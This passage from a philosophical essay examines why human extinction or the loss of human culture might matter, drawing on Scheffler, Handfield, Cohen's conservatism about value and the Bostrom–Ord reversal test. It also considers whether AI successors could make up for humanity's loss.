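Another critic, Owen Clifton, considers the idea that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. In an abstract published by Queen's University, he says that this idea faces more robust versions of the kinds of objections raised against the utilitarian one. For example, "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people." Frick can agree that we need not create more reasoners, because he values humanity as a whole, with its capacity to reason, rather than each instance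 of reasoning. But he still has to explain why that whole is more valuable than the reasoning that goes on in it.

### Whether anyone could complain

Finneron-Burns makes a more radical objection in an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She uses contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. The grounds for rejecting a principle must concern what it would mean for a person, so nobody can reject one merely because it would reduce the total happiness in the universe, or on behalf of a natural object such as a canyon.

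She considers four reasons for thinking that extinction would be wrong. It would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who are never born don't exist to have a complaint, and a civilization is not a person. If everyone freely and contentedly chose not to have children, a contractualist would find nothing wrong with the resulting extinction. Her position comes close to the equivalence view, though it counts psychological harm as well as death.

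One reply is that Scanlon offers contractualism only as an account of what people owe to one another, and he accepts that there can be other reasons to protect valuable things that are not persons. For example, letting a great forest die for no reason might be terrible even if it wronged nobody. Frick could say the same about humanity, but he wants his reasons to be moral ones, and a strict contractualist would hesitate to call them that.

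The objection is also weaker against the concern for culture than against the concern about extinction. The first of the two futures is full of people, and any of them could complain of having no say in government. Contractualists could consider this complaint because it is a personal reason, but they could not object to the loss of a culture just because the culture was valuable.

### How much extra value there is

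In *Why prevent human extinction?*, the philosopher James Fanciullo (2024) asks how much value humanity is supposed to have beyond the wellbeing of the people in it. He admits that the idea of such value is intuitively more attractive than his own view that only wellbeing matters. The views he criticizes include Frick's and that of Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that past people made sacrifices for the future of the species, and that we owe it to them to make those sacrifices worthwhile.

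Fanciullo first compares extinction with a future in which every life is miserable and can never improve. To set aside the badness of early death, he supposes that humanity dies out peacefully after the last generation lives out their lives. Almost everyone should prefer extinction here, so any extra value humanity has cannot outweigh unlimited misery.

Fanciullo then considers lives much closer to the line between worth living and not worth living. To illustrate his argument with numbers, suppose the future contains a million lives. A life barely worth living counts as +1, a life barely not worth living as −1, and extinction as 0. If every life is +1, continuing is clearly better than extinction. If every life is −1, he assumes that people like Frick would agree that extinction is better.

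If a million lives start at +1 and drop to −1 one at a time, their total wellbeing is zero halfway through. The next drop brings it to −2, and on Fanciullo's view, extinction is then better. What should someone who thinks humanity has extra value say?

Suppose one life in the future changes from barely worth living to barely not worth living. If people who think humanity has value beyond the lives in it agree that this change makes the future no longer better than extinction, then that extra value is no greater than the difference between the two versions of that life. This is a tiny amount for something philosophers describe as humanity's final value.

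Anyone who thinks the future is still better than extinction at the halfway mark must accept that it stops being better at some later point. Where that point falls depends on how much humanity is worth. If humanity is worth 1,000, changing 500 lives past the halfway mark makes the future exactly as good as extinction, and if it is worth 100,000, that takes 50,000 lives. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such figures.

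Defenders could reply that these futures and extinction are *imprecisely equal*. Parfit illustrated this by asking whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more paper by Einstein would not have made him the greater. Continuing and dying out might be similarly hard to rank when total wellbeing is only slightly negative. Fanciullo finds this coherent but thinks it only moves the problem. As more lives become bad, the future must at some point become worse than extinction rather than imprecisely equal to it, and any particular point is hard to justify. It could be the point at which the last good life disappears, but he doubts that one life among so many could make this difference.

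Fanciullo concedes that none of this proves that humanity lacks extra value, since the exact weight of that value may be a fact we don't know. He still thinks we should be suspicious of the idea of such value, because the view that humanity has none gives a clear answer in every case.

The clarity comes partly from the example, which stipulates how good each life is. In practice, nobody can say exactly when a life stops being worth living. Most people who care about more than one thing also can't say exactly how much of one they would trade for another. They may reasonably believe that both paintings and fingers matter without knowing how many paintings a museum should let burn to save a visitor from losing a finger. Counting only wellbeing can also lead to strange results. As Clifton notes, a dystopia can contain more net happiness than a utopia. Ten trillion people at +1 have more total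 wellbeing than 10 billion people at +100, though few would want to move from the second world to the first.

Fanciullo's objection is therefore a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that humanity's extra value is large, but not a good reason to conclude that it is zero. Finneron-Burns raises a similar worry about climate change, where people may have to give up things they enjoy so that humanity can last longer. She is not sure whether any value of humanity could outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up. The same difficulty would arise if people had to accept slower medical progress to protect their culture, and we can't work out from Frick's list of capacities or the ideal goods how much slower would be too slow.

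### Whether the argument protects culture

Frick's argument supports preserving certain human capacities as well as the species. If humanity is valuable because people can reason, respond to moral reasons and make art, keeping the species alive without these capacities would not preserve that value. On this view, there would be little reason to sustain the victims of the Stupid Virus, who lost the ability to reason, except for their own sake.

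Frick's argument less clearly requires people to *use* their capacities. In the first future, they could still learn to compose, but they don't. Whether that is enough depends on what Frick means by a flourishing state. These people are flourishing if that means being healthy and content, but not if it means exercising the capacities that make humanity special. Frick deliberately takes no position on what makes a life go well, so his argument needs a further premise to settle the choice between the two futures. The second reading seems to fit his list better, because it would be strange to cherish humanity for its music and not mind if people stopped making it.

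Particular cultures get less protection, because people could keep every capacity on the list while speaking one language and making art in a single worldwide style. Frick does think cultures can have final value, and he names languages among the things whose survival we should care about. Someone could therefore make the same argument for Welsh or Noh theatre, but they would have to start from what is valuable about Welsh or Noh, since humanity would survive the loss of either.

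Frick says we should sustain humanity, an existing thing that has the capacities on his list, and he compares it to works of art. A perfect copy of the Sphinx would not make up for destroying the original. G. A. Cohen defended a general form of this idea. If humanity is valuable in this way, an AI successor with every capacity on Frick's list would not make up for the loss of humanity.

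## How present lives depend on a human future

Frick thinks humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake, whatever people alive today need. Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that people alive today rely on others living after them, even if they expect nothing after their own death. He calls this continued human life "the afterlife", though he doesn't mean personal survival. If he is right, losing the human future would be bad for people who already exist, so someone with a person-affecting view could object to it too.

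### Doomsday and infertility

Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects that most people would feel "profound dismay" even though they wouldn't live to see it, and that few would weigh the end of friendship and joy against the end of torture and injustice before reacting. He infers that people care about more than their own experiences, that they don't simply want the best total of consequences, and that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. Michael Cholbi replies in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that these attitudes are less closely connected to the dismay than Scheffler supposes.

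The asteroid also kills your children and friends, and horror at their deaths could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, but nobody will come after them. Someone who finds this terrible cannot be reacting to the early deaths of people they love.

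James imagines an apathy so widespread that the British government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. Scheffler needs only a weaker prediction, which he calls the *afterlife conjecture* and admits is speculative. He thinks people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about how they went.

A simpler explanation for the despair is that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler supposes that robots could care for them, but still finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity as calmly as they face their own deaths. The shock of the news might also explain some of the despair, but he doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would feel much better, because they might never have gained any confidence in their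 activities.

### From reactions to dependence

In the doomsday scenario, a cancer researcher has reason to lose motivation because a cure may be decades away, and even one discovered tomorrow would help patients only for a short time. People unsurprisingly give up on goals they cannot reach. Scheffler is more struck that researchers happily work towards a cure they expect to come after their own deaths. The project can succeed without them as long as other people are there to continue it and benefit from it. The infertility scenario gives researchers less reason to lose motivation than doomsday does, since a treatment that arrived within ten years would still help an ageing population for decades.

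Scheffler describes traditions as practices that exist to preserve what people value beyond a single life or generation. A cantor who teaches the children of her synagogue the melodies her own teacher taught her can think of herself as looking after something that will one day belong to others. The tradition also gives her a place in a future she will not see, so that this future becomes "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. In an infertile world, she could still sing the melodies, but she would have no children to teach.

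Scheffler's argument goes from such reactions to a claim about value, roughly as follows:

1. If we learned that humanity was about to end, many of our activities would matter less to us.
2. We would see the news as a *reason* for this change.
3. A false belief that humanity would continue would not give the activities their value back.
4. So we implicitly think that their value depends on people actually living after us.
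5. If we are right about that, much of what we value now does depend on a human future.

The second step distinguishes the end of humanity from something like a mineral deficiency that made people listless. A deficiency could cause the cantor to stop caring about her melodies, but she would not think it showed that they were unimportant. To support the third step, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that offers either to restore humanity's future or to give everyone a drug that makes them believe humanity has one. Few people would consider the offers equally good.

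The drug also shows how Scheffler's view differs from the equivalence view. An equivalence theorist can count despair in the infertile world as part of the suffering involved in going extinct. But on Scheffler's view, people who had taken the drug would still have lost something, even though they would feel no despair.

The fifth step is the least secure, because people might be wrong to lose confidence. Scheffler doubts that they would be wrong about cancer research, which would achieve less, or about efforts to keep a tradition alive. He is less certain about a historian who abandons his research on the Bulgarian army. The research may be as valuable as ever, or the historian may have discovered that its value depended on human history continuing.

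Some things would clearly still matter to people in an infertile world. They would want relief from severe pain, and Scheffler expects them to go on valuing friendship. They might also enjoy Monopoly, though he points out that putting a hotel on a square never really mattered.

Scheffler also argues that, in one respect, the survival of humanity matters more to us than our own. The prospect of everyone now alive dying within about a century causes no general crisis, but the prospect of nobody coming after them would. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures for the Boston Review, warns against treating a necessary condition as more important than the things it makes possible. The Big Bang, for example, is also necessary for anything to matter to anyone. Scheffler can reply that people care about humanity's future for its own sake, which they don't about the Big Bang.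 But Johnston explains the different reactions to the two prospects in another way. People learn to love one another as mortals, so they have already partly come to terms with those deaths, but they don't similarly expect the species to end. Present lives could therefore depend on a human future even if Scheffler is wrong about which loss matters more.

### Why the date matters

Humanity will end some day whatever anyone does. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. His doctor assures him that this is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's own death. People seem to need humanity to last for a long, indefinite time after them, but not forever. Scheffler is not sure they have a reason for this distinction,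 and suspects they simply don't know how to think about billions of years.

The examples suggest a better answer, which is that it matters when the end comes. An asteroid next month would prevent a cure for cancer, while the end of the universe would come long after the cure had spared countless people pain. The cantor may hope that people will sing her melodies for many generations, and an end in five billion years allows plenty of time for that. She will be disappointed if she wants them sung forever, but few projects are that ambitious.

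Johnston raises a more serious difficulty. If a life can be worthwhile only when later people also live worthwhile lives, then human life resembles a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones and collapses when no new investors arrive. The last generation will have no successors, so its members' lives would not be worthwhile. The same would then be true of the generation before them, and so on back to the first human beings. Since humanity will end, it would follow that nobody's life has ever been worthwhile.

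Johnston is unsure whether Scheffler would accept this demanding condition. Scheffler makes the weaker claim that humanity must have a future, which alone does not imply that the last generation's failure extends to earlier generations. But Johnston doubts that one can comfortably stop at the weaker claim. He would be just as demoralized, and in some moods more so, by a future in which people did nothing but take part in reality shows as by humanity having no future.

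The regress is a bigger problem for some projects than for others. If a patient in humanity's last century is cured of cancer, her relief matters even though nobody comes after her, so the research behind the cure was worthwhile. Traditions are more vulnerable. If the only point of learning a melody were to teach it to someone else, the last person to learn it would have done so for nothing, and so would everyone before her. But people also enjoy singing, which makes a melody worth learning even if nobody learns it after them.

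Johnston answers that joy in food, conversation, music and friendship needs no later generation to justify it, and that even the last people could be thankful for what human lives had contained. He thinks this also refutes Scheffler's weaker claim. It counts against Scheffler's most sweeping statement, that the very idea of things mattering is insecure unless humanity has a future. But the cantor would still have no pupil, however much she enjoyed these things, so the more modest claim that *many* projects depend on later people survives.

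### How the species should end

Frick objects that an interest of this kind fades over the centuries. The cantor may care whether people sing her melodies in 2150, but it would be odd if her life went worse because they had stopped by the year 5000. Johnston notes that, from a purely self-regarding point of view, even terrible global warming might be acceptable if it came after the next few generations. One could reply that the cantor cares about her pupils, whose lives will depend on pupils of their own, and so on, but her concern will probably weaken with each generation of pupils.

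The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, accepts that the interest is local. He argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning that they depend on particular people's attachments and projects, and that they belong mainly to the last few generations. He writes the wellbeing of generation *i* as

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

where *n* is the number of generations there will ever be. The private goods *p* are those that a generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods *s* come from later generations carrying on its projects.

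Suppose, with invented numbers, that every generation has private goods worth 6 and gains 1 more for each of the next three generations that continues its work. If there are ten generations, the first seven have 9 each, the eighth has 8, the ninth has 7 and the tenth has 6. Adding an eleventh generation raises the eighth, ninth and tenth by 1 each and leaves the first seven unchanged. The eleventh is now last and has only 6, but its members would not otherwise have existed, so adding it makes nobody worse off. Each generation that faces extinction therefore has a reason to delay it, even though some generation must be last. The model also avoids Johnston's regress, because the last generation still has its private goods.

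Handfield grants that these reasons have some impartial weight, since a benevolent observer would also want people's projects to succeed. But he is sceptical of most reasons that don't concern anyone's wellbeing. He sees no value in a species lasting longer for its own sake, though Frick would disagree. He also doubts that preserving the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery for a while after human extinction would justify giving one person a painful kick in the shins.

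The partial reasons can also favor creating another generation when doing so would be wrong. Suppose the eleventh generation would have private goods of −10 because the Earth had become almost uninhabitable. The tenth would still gain 1 from having its projects continued, but only by creating people with wretched lives. Handfield thinks our descendants will almost certainly face such a choice if they survive long enough. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant, and even people who had moved to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. A good exit would then mean deciding to have no more children and letting projects they love end. He expects this to take courage, because people with so much to lose may not want to see that it is time to stop.

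None of this supports ending humanity now. Handfield assumes for the sake of argument that adding sufficiently good lives makes the world better. On that assumption, humanity would have a reason to continue even after a nuclear war if there were a chance that later generations would flourish.

Handfield also considers the opposite conflict, in which future people are happy but have replaced our institutions with practices we find hateful. We might then have a partial reason to prefer that they never exist, even though the world would be better with them. He thinks this conflict is less likely, and adds that such people might barely count as our cultural descendants. The first of the two futures that opened this discussion, in which contented people have given up music and politics, is a milder case. Today's composers and campaigners would lose shared goods, while billions of later people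 would gain years of life. If only the model's two kinds of goods count, it is hard to see how that loss could outweigh the gain.

### Artificial heirs

In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether nonhuman persons could take our place. He thinks they might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that their arrival would seem as good as our own survival, partly because they would not make the future feel personal in the same way. But he also hopes that later generations will share our most important values, so human survival alone would not fully satisfy him.

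Handfield puts less weight on biology. He thinks our lives would be no better if unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would. In his view, future achievements benefit us only if they are culturally continuous with our own, but he does not require their creators to be human. AIs that had learned from human teachers would have a much better claim to continuity than the aliens.

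Cancer research keeps its value no matter who does it, as long as there are still human patients. A scientist who wanted to find the cure herself may be disappointed if someone else does, but the patients will still recover. If AIs have replaced people, however, nobody is left to cure, and only the biological knowledge remains. Pure mathematics would keep much more of its value, because that value doesn't depend on having patients to treat.

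A novelist needs readers who can appreciate a book. If the AIs were not conscious, a novelist who took comfort in being read by them would be rather like someone who had taken Scheffler's drug.

The cantor's case is harder because full public prayer in Judaism traditionally requires ten adult Jews, and singing every melody perfectly would not make a machine a Jew. A secular choir could more easily accept an AI that had sung with it for years. Projects that aim at the survival of a particular people would fare worst. Someone who has worked all her life so that there will still be Armenians has not succeeded if only machines speak Armenian.

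## Whether to keep what exists when something better could replace it

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Philosophers call this *conservatism about value*, and one does not have to be on the political right to accept it. AI successors might one day make better music than people do and govern more fairly, but if Cohen is right, that alone does not mean we should welcome them.

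### The college and the sculpture

Cohen imagines a college that exists to give undergraduates an excellent education and has no doctoral students. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students because this would improve the undergraduate teaching. An older professor objects that the college should consider what it *is* as well as what good it might do. Teaching only undergraduates is part of its identity, and he thinks that identity is worth preserving because many members want to keep it and because the college is "a valuable social creation".

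Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, find two of Cohen's ideas in this speech. *Particular valuing* is valuing something as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. People who have never visited the college can value it this way. *Personal valuing* is valuing something because of its relation to oneself, as members value their own college. A musician may keep the damaged instrument she learned on, even though it is worth nothing to anyone else.

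*Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular valuing with an imagined case. Suppose Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material, and later found that he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who cares only about how much beauty there is should let him do it. Cohen's conservative would agree that *Eve* would be better but still refuse, because she values *David* itself as well as its beauty. She would be delighted if there were enough material for both.

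Cohen's third idea is that we should accept some things as *given* instead of trying to shape or control them. He describes a man who inspects his own body, brain included, and keeps replacing defective bits of flesh with perfect artificial parts. Cohen calls this "ghastly", though not everyone will agree. Cohen's idea is hard to apply because a tumour is as much a given as a sense of humour, and we would need a way to tell which to accept.

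### What the bias does not protect

The bias can be outweighed. Suppose a family has a slow, arthritic old dog, Jessie, and a friend offers them a livelier puppy if they put her down. Pugh and colleagues expect a family that values Jessie to refuse. If she were blind, deaf and in pain, putting her down might be right, but on Cohen's view the family should still regret losing her. Cohen held that justice always overrides the bias.

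The bias also does not apply to everything that exists. The philosopher Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, points out that leaving things as they are sometimes preserves injustice or harm, which conservatism about value does not support. It gives no reason to preserve malaria or a caste system, for example.

Cohen does not say how strong the bias should be. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes an earlier version of his essay, in which he asks readers not to expect him to say how far our practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. So we cannot use his view to decide how long a delay in medicine would be worth accepting to save a musical tradition. His view also gives some support to the patients who need that medicine. Nebel's examples of valuable things that we have reason to preserve include the *Mona Lisa*,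 the University of Oxford and a woman from Boise called Jane Doe. If Jane dies because a drug came too late, something irreplaceable is lost, and other people's happiness will not make up for it.

We may not need the bias at all. Pugh and colleagues change the Michelangelo story so that he has enough material to carve *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes, he wants to destroy *Eve* to make something even better. This seems much easier to accept than destroying *David*. Both sculptures exist, but only *David* has been admired for centuries, so perhaps we want to protect history rather than mere existence.

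*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) says that consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, can count a thing's historical significance as one source of its final value. *David* might then be worth more than *Eve*, so keeping it would just be choosing the better thing. But the paper grants that, intuitively, we may have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create new ones.

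Languages and parliaments are old, so both explanations give us some reason to keep them. The explanations differ on what could make up for losing them. If historical significance simply adds to the total value, a valuable enough AI civilization would compensate for the end of ours, and after a thousand years it would have a history too. On Cohen's view, we could still have reason to refuse the exchange even if the AI civilization were more valuable than ours.

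### Human nature, envy included

Cohen applies his view to human beings, asking whether we should eliminate envy if genetic manipulation made this possible. He says he would not want to remove all our bad features, and suspects this is partly because they belong to the package that makes us "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". He gives two reasons to preserve human beings as they are: they have a certain kind of value, and "they are us".

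This avoids a problem for many opponents of human enhancement, who say that human nature is special but struggle to explain why. Blind evolution produced our nature and could easily have produced a different one. Cohen can accept this. If we had evolved differently, we would have had reason to keep that other nature instead, just as the older professor would have defended a different college if he had spent his life there.

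But Pugh and colleagues point out that existing humans are particular people, and it is not obvious that "humanity" is something beyond them that we can conserve. Someone who will be born in 2300 does not exist yet, so altering her genes would not destroy anything about her that we now value.

Practices fit Cohen's view more easily. Nebel takes the principle to cover practices and traditions as well as objects. Choral singing and parliamentary debate exist now, and both would disappear in the future where healthy, contented people let machines do everything. Conservatism about value therefore gives a more straightforward objection to losing a culture than to editing an embryo.

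In their later paper, the three philosophers try to build the strongest version of Cohen's argument. They set aside his claims about the nature of value and turn the thought that "they are us" into a case for partiality towards humanity (whether such partiality is a prejudice is a separate dispute). Human beings share a history in which they developed the capacities that set them apart from other animals and produced science, art and a good deal of wellbeing. Because we belong to that history, we have reason to care whether it continues, and so to resist changes that would end it. On this view, we could decline to be replaced even if we admitted that our replacements would be cleverer and happier.

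Kahane and colleagues think this reason is weaker than our reasons to respect and protect persons of any species. It might still be strong enough when we decide what sorts of beings to create, because nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. They conclude that it can justify refusing to replace humans with superior "post-humans", and the same reasoning seems to cover AI successors. It would not so easily justify slowing medical research, since the people who would miss out on treatment already exist.

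### Enhancements that conserve

The same philosophers had concluded in 2013 that Cohen's view does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement, and they say much the same about the stronger version. Their main reason is that some enhancements preserve what we value. In one example, Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and add thirty years to his life. Ageing would have taken his memory and hearing, so someone who wants to conserve valuable things should presumably approve. In another, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage, giving up one feature of himself to save something he values far more.

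Valuable things can also change without being lost. Cohen wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". The college has acquired plumbing and electricity, and nobody thinks this made it a different place. Pugh and colleagues call a change *organic* if it fits with the thing's history and keeps enough of its form and function. Putting a glass tower in the main quad or turning the chapel into a gym would not qualify. Speed doesn't determine whether a change is organic, since workers could install the wiring in a week, and a glass tower would be just as intrusive if it took fifty years to build.

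Pugh and colleagues admit that the idea is vague, but it still seems to capture something, and some objections to enhancement still hold. For example, the philosopher Robert Sparrow has discussed ensuring that all new babies are girls, which could count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's view gives us a reason against this, even if the results would be better, because it would break so radically with human life up to now.

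In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies counts John Danaher among the philosophers who defend enhancement on conservative grounds. Danaher argues that the greater threat to what we now value comes from machines outside the body. Suppose a hospital buys robotic surgeons that are more precise than human ones and never get tired. Patients may do better, but a human surgeon loses the work that gave her life much of its meaning. The hospital could instead have given its surgeons drugs to steady their hands and improve their concentration. Danaher argues similarly about government. If officials defer to algorithms that hardly anyone understands, citizens can no longer follow or challenge the decisions that affect them. Cognitive enhancement might help them keep up.

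Danaher grants that a conservative would ideally resist both the robots and the drugs, but he doubts that this is feasible. He also accepts that automation may well progress faster than biomedical enhancement, which he says makes enhancement more urgent. But urgency does not make a drug arrive sooner, and a drug that steadies a surgeon's hands will not keep her in work for long if the robots improve every year. Danaher's argument does show that someone who accepts Cohen's view cannot simply oppose every new technology, because people who are left exactly as they are could lose much of what they do.

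### The reversal test

All of this assumes that we are right to want to keep what we have, when we may just prefer what we are used to. Psychologists and economists have found that people often favour an option merely because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Respondents chose from six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% chose to keep their less reliable service and only 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. It is very unlikely that most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

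Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Their test for it works as follows when applied to intelligence:

1. Someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were safe and affordable. People might get bored more easily, for example, or invent worse weapons.
2. We ask whether safely *lowering* intelligence would be good. Almost everyone says no.
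3. The critic must then believe that human intelligence is at a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
4. Intelligence could have had many different levels, and few of them are likely to be local optima. It would be surprising if ours just happened to be one.
5. The critic therefore owes us an explanation. If she has none, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

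The test shifts the burden of proof to the critic but does not show that she is wrong. Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might give, one of which is that evolution has already found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But a large brain needed a lot of energy when food was scarce, and the birth canal limited the size of babies' heads. Supermarkets and caesarean sections have relaxed both constraints. Evolution also favours traits that help people reproduce, which may not be the traits that make their lives go well.

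She could instead point to the disruption of switching, which might be a good reason for the United States not to adopt the metric system. Cleverer children would need new school curricula, but schools rewrite these anyway, and the benefits of greater intelligence would last much longer than the disruption. Third, she could say that the consequences are too uncertain. Bostrom and Ord reply that they might be unexpectedly good as well as unexpectedly bad, and that cleverer people might be better at preventing disasters.

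The fourth explanation is that we have no reason to create better-off people in place of other people, as a person-affecting view may imply. But people who are already alive could benefit from having cleverer doctors, and few of us would choose to become even a little less intelligent. If losing some intelligence would be bad for us, then gaining some would plausibly be good.

Bostrom and Ord offer a second version of the test. A poison that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply and cannot be removed. Scientists develop a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel out the damage, so everyone takes it. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord say that if this result is good,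 it should also be good when people who were never poisoned use the therapy to enhance themselves.

This is a strong argument against someone whose only objection to enhancement is a feeling that our present intelligence is about right. It is less effective against people who worry about losing human culture. Someone who objects to a future in which fewer people make music would probably think it wonderful if more people did. She doesn't believe the present amount of music is the best possible, so the test gives us no reason to suspect her of bias. The same is true of someone who wants people to govern themselves and thinks they do too little of it already.

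The test is also designed for something we can increase or decrease by a small amount. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that its results tend to be less definite when the change is very large, and replacing human beings with AI is about as large a change as one could imagine. There may be many levels of intelligence better than ours, but we can infer little from this about whether a world without people would be better.

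### When it is rational to prefer the status quo

Nebel accepts that people tend to prefer the status quo, and argues that this is sometimes fully rational. He uses "status quo bias" to mean the tendency itself, whether or not it is a mistake.

Keeping what exists when something better could replace it is often a mistake. Suppose a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, reversing every road sign and giving drivers vivid memories of having always driven on that side, so that the switch costs nothing and causes no extra accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because British drivers already use it. Losing a child is different, because it makes sense to cherish a child for her own sake but not a side of the road. Nebel illustrates conservatism about value with the Book of Job, in which God allows Satan to kill Job's children and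 later gives him ten more. Even if the new children are just as good as the old ones, Job has reason to wish that he had never lost the first.

Conservatism about value can therefore provide the explanation that the reversal test calls for. Someone might oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence because either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life. She can hold this view while accepting that another way of life might be better. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the reasons for enhancement could still outweigh her reasons against it.

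Cohen thought the reversal test did not apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord were discussing how good the consequences of a change would be, and he was not telling anyone to produce the best consequences. Nebel disagrees. If we have reason to preserve valuable things, the world may be better in one respect when we do, and this is a claim about consequences. So Cohen does have to answer the test, though he has a reply.

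A sceptic can reply that philosophers may find conservatism about value plausible only because of status quo bias, in which case conservatism cannot be used to defend the bias. Pugh and colleagues suspect something similar, and Nebel agrees that Cohen's view reflects the bias, though he does not think this makes it irrational. It is hard to see how the reversal test could settle the question. The examples of Job and *David* are persuasive, but the sceptic can say that our attachments have distorted our judgment about those too.

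*Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the problem by proposing that certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it. The reason to keep *David* would then be what the sculpture is like, rather than a general preference for existing things. This seems a promising way to defend particular practices, because defenders must say what is worth keeping about them. It would also be harder to use as an excuse for keeping everything.

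Janhonen (2023) offers a less ambitious defence in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggesting that our inclination to leave things alone probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may be a good reason for caution when nobody understands what a change will do. But as Bostrom and Ord point out, something can be adaptive without being good for us. And someone who objects only out of caution would stop once she knew the replacement was safe, while Cohen's conservative would still object.

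### What earlier generations would have mourned

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett have both compared AI replacing people to each human generation replacing the last. This comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to preserve present culture. A devout villager in 1500 would probably have been horrified to learn that many of his descendants would stop going to church and marry whomever they liked, but few of us wish he could have prevented it. If he had no right to stop his culture from changing, it is not clear why we should be able to stop ours.

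Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of human beings, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or jokes, and might sensibly have voted to stay as they were. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over the past several generations, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people have become much less violent. Pugh and colleagues do not think we should lament either change, and they doubt that Cohen would have wanted us to.

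One reply is that many of the things we are glad to have lost were unjust or harmful, so Cohen's view gives no reason to keep them. The villager had no good reason to preserve smallpox or serfdom. But he would have lost good things too, such as songs that everyone in the village knew by heart. He could have been right to mourn the songs even if he would have been wrong to stop the changes that ended them. This is consistent with Cohen's view, which still counts the end of something valuable as a loss when the change was worth accepting.

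People whose values have changed will usually approve of the change, so our approval of the last five hundred years is weak evidence that they went well. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose work Davies discusses, takes an example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with emotionless "pod people" who are content and do not miss their emotions. Agar thinks it would still be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would be glad of it afterwards. Davies gives the more ordinary example of a young radical who worries that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Knowing that she would enjoy it by then does not seem a good reason to stop worrying. We have better evidence that those centuries went well, such as the number of children who no longer die of smallpox, but this doesn't show that every other change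 was an improvement.

The comparison with generations also leaves out that humanity would end if we refused to have children, whereas our children can still succeed us if we refuse to create AI successors. Pugh and colleagues even suggest that Cohen's view favours extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations. Someone who accepts that implication will also regard ordinary generational replacement as a loss, and will not be reassured to hear that AI would be more of the same.

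The best reply, though, concerns how one generation gives way to the next. Kahane and colleagues compare humanity's history to a person's life. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being five, but on some theories she is still the same person, because she remembers being sixty, at sixty she remembered being forty, and so on back. A culture can change completely and still have this kind of continuity. The villager's grandchildren learned his songs and altered a few of them, and their grandchildren wrote new ones. He might not recognize anything a choir in his village sings today, but some people in every generation learned from those who came before.

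This reply is compatible with AI successors. If AIs learned from people and worked alongside them for centuries, their civilization might continue ours much as ours continues the villager's. Kahane and colleagues accept that even radical changes to human nature could preserve our shared history if they came gradually enough. But the reply is an objection to an AI that wiped people out and started again. It is also an objection to the future in which healthy people give up music and politics, even though that change is too gradual for any generation to notice. The villager's descendants replaced his songs with others, whereas in that future each generation teaches its children a little less than it learned, until nothing is left to teach.

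## Preference for one's own kind and the charge of speciesism

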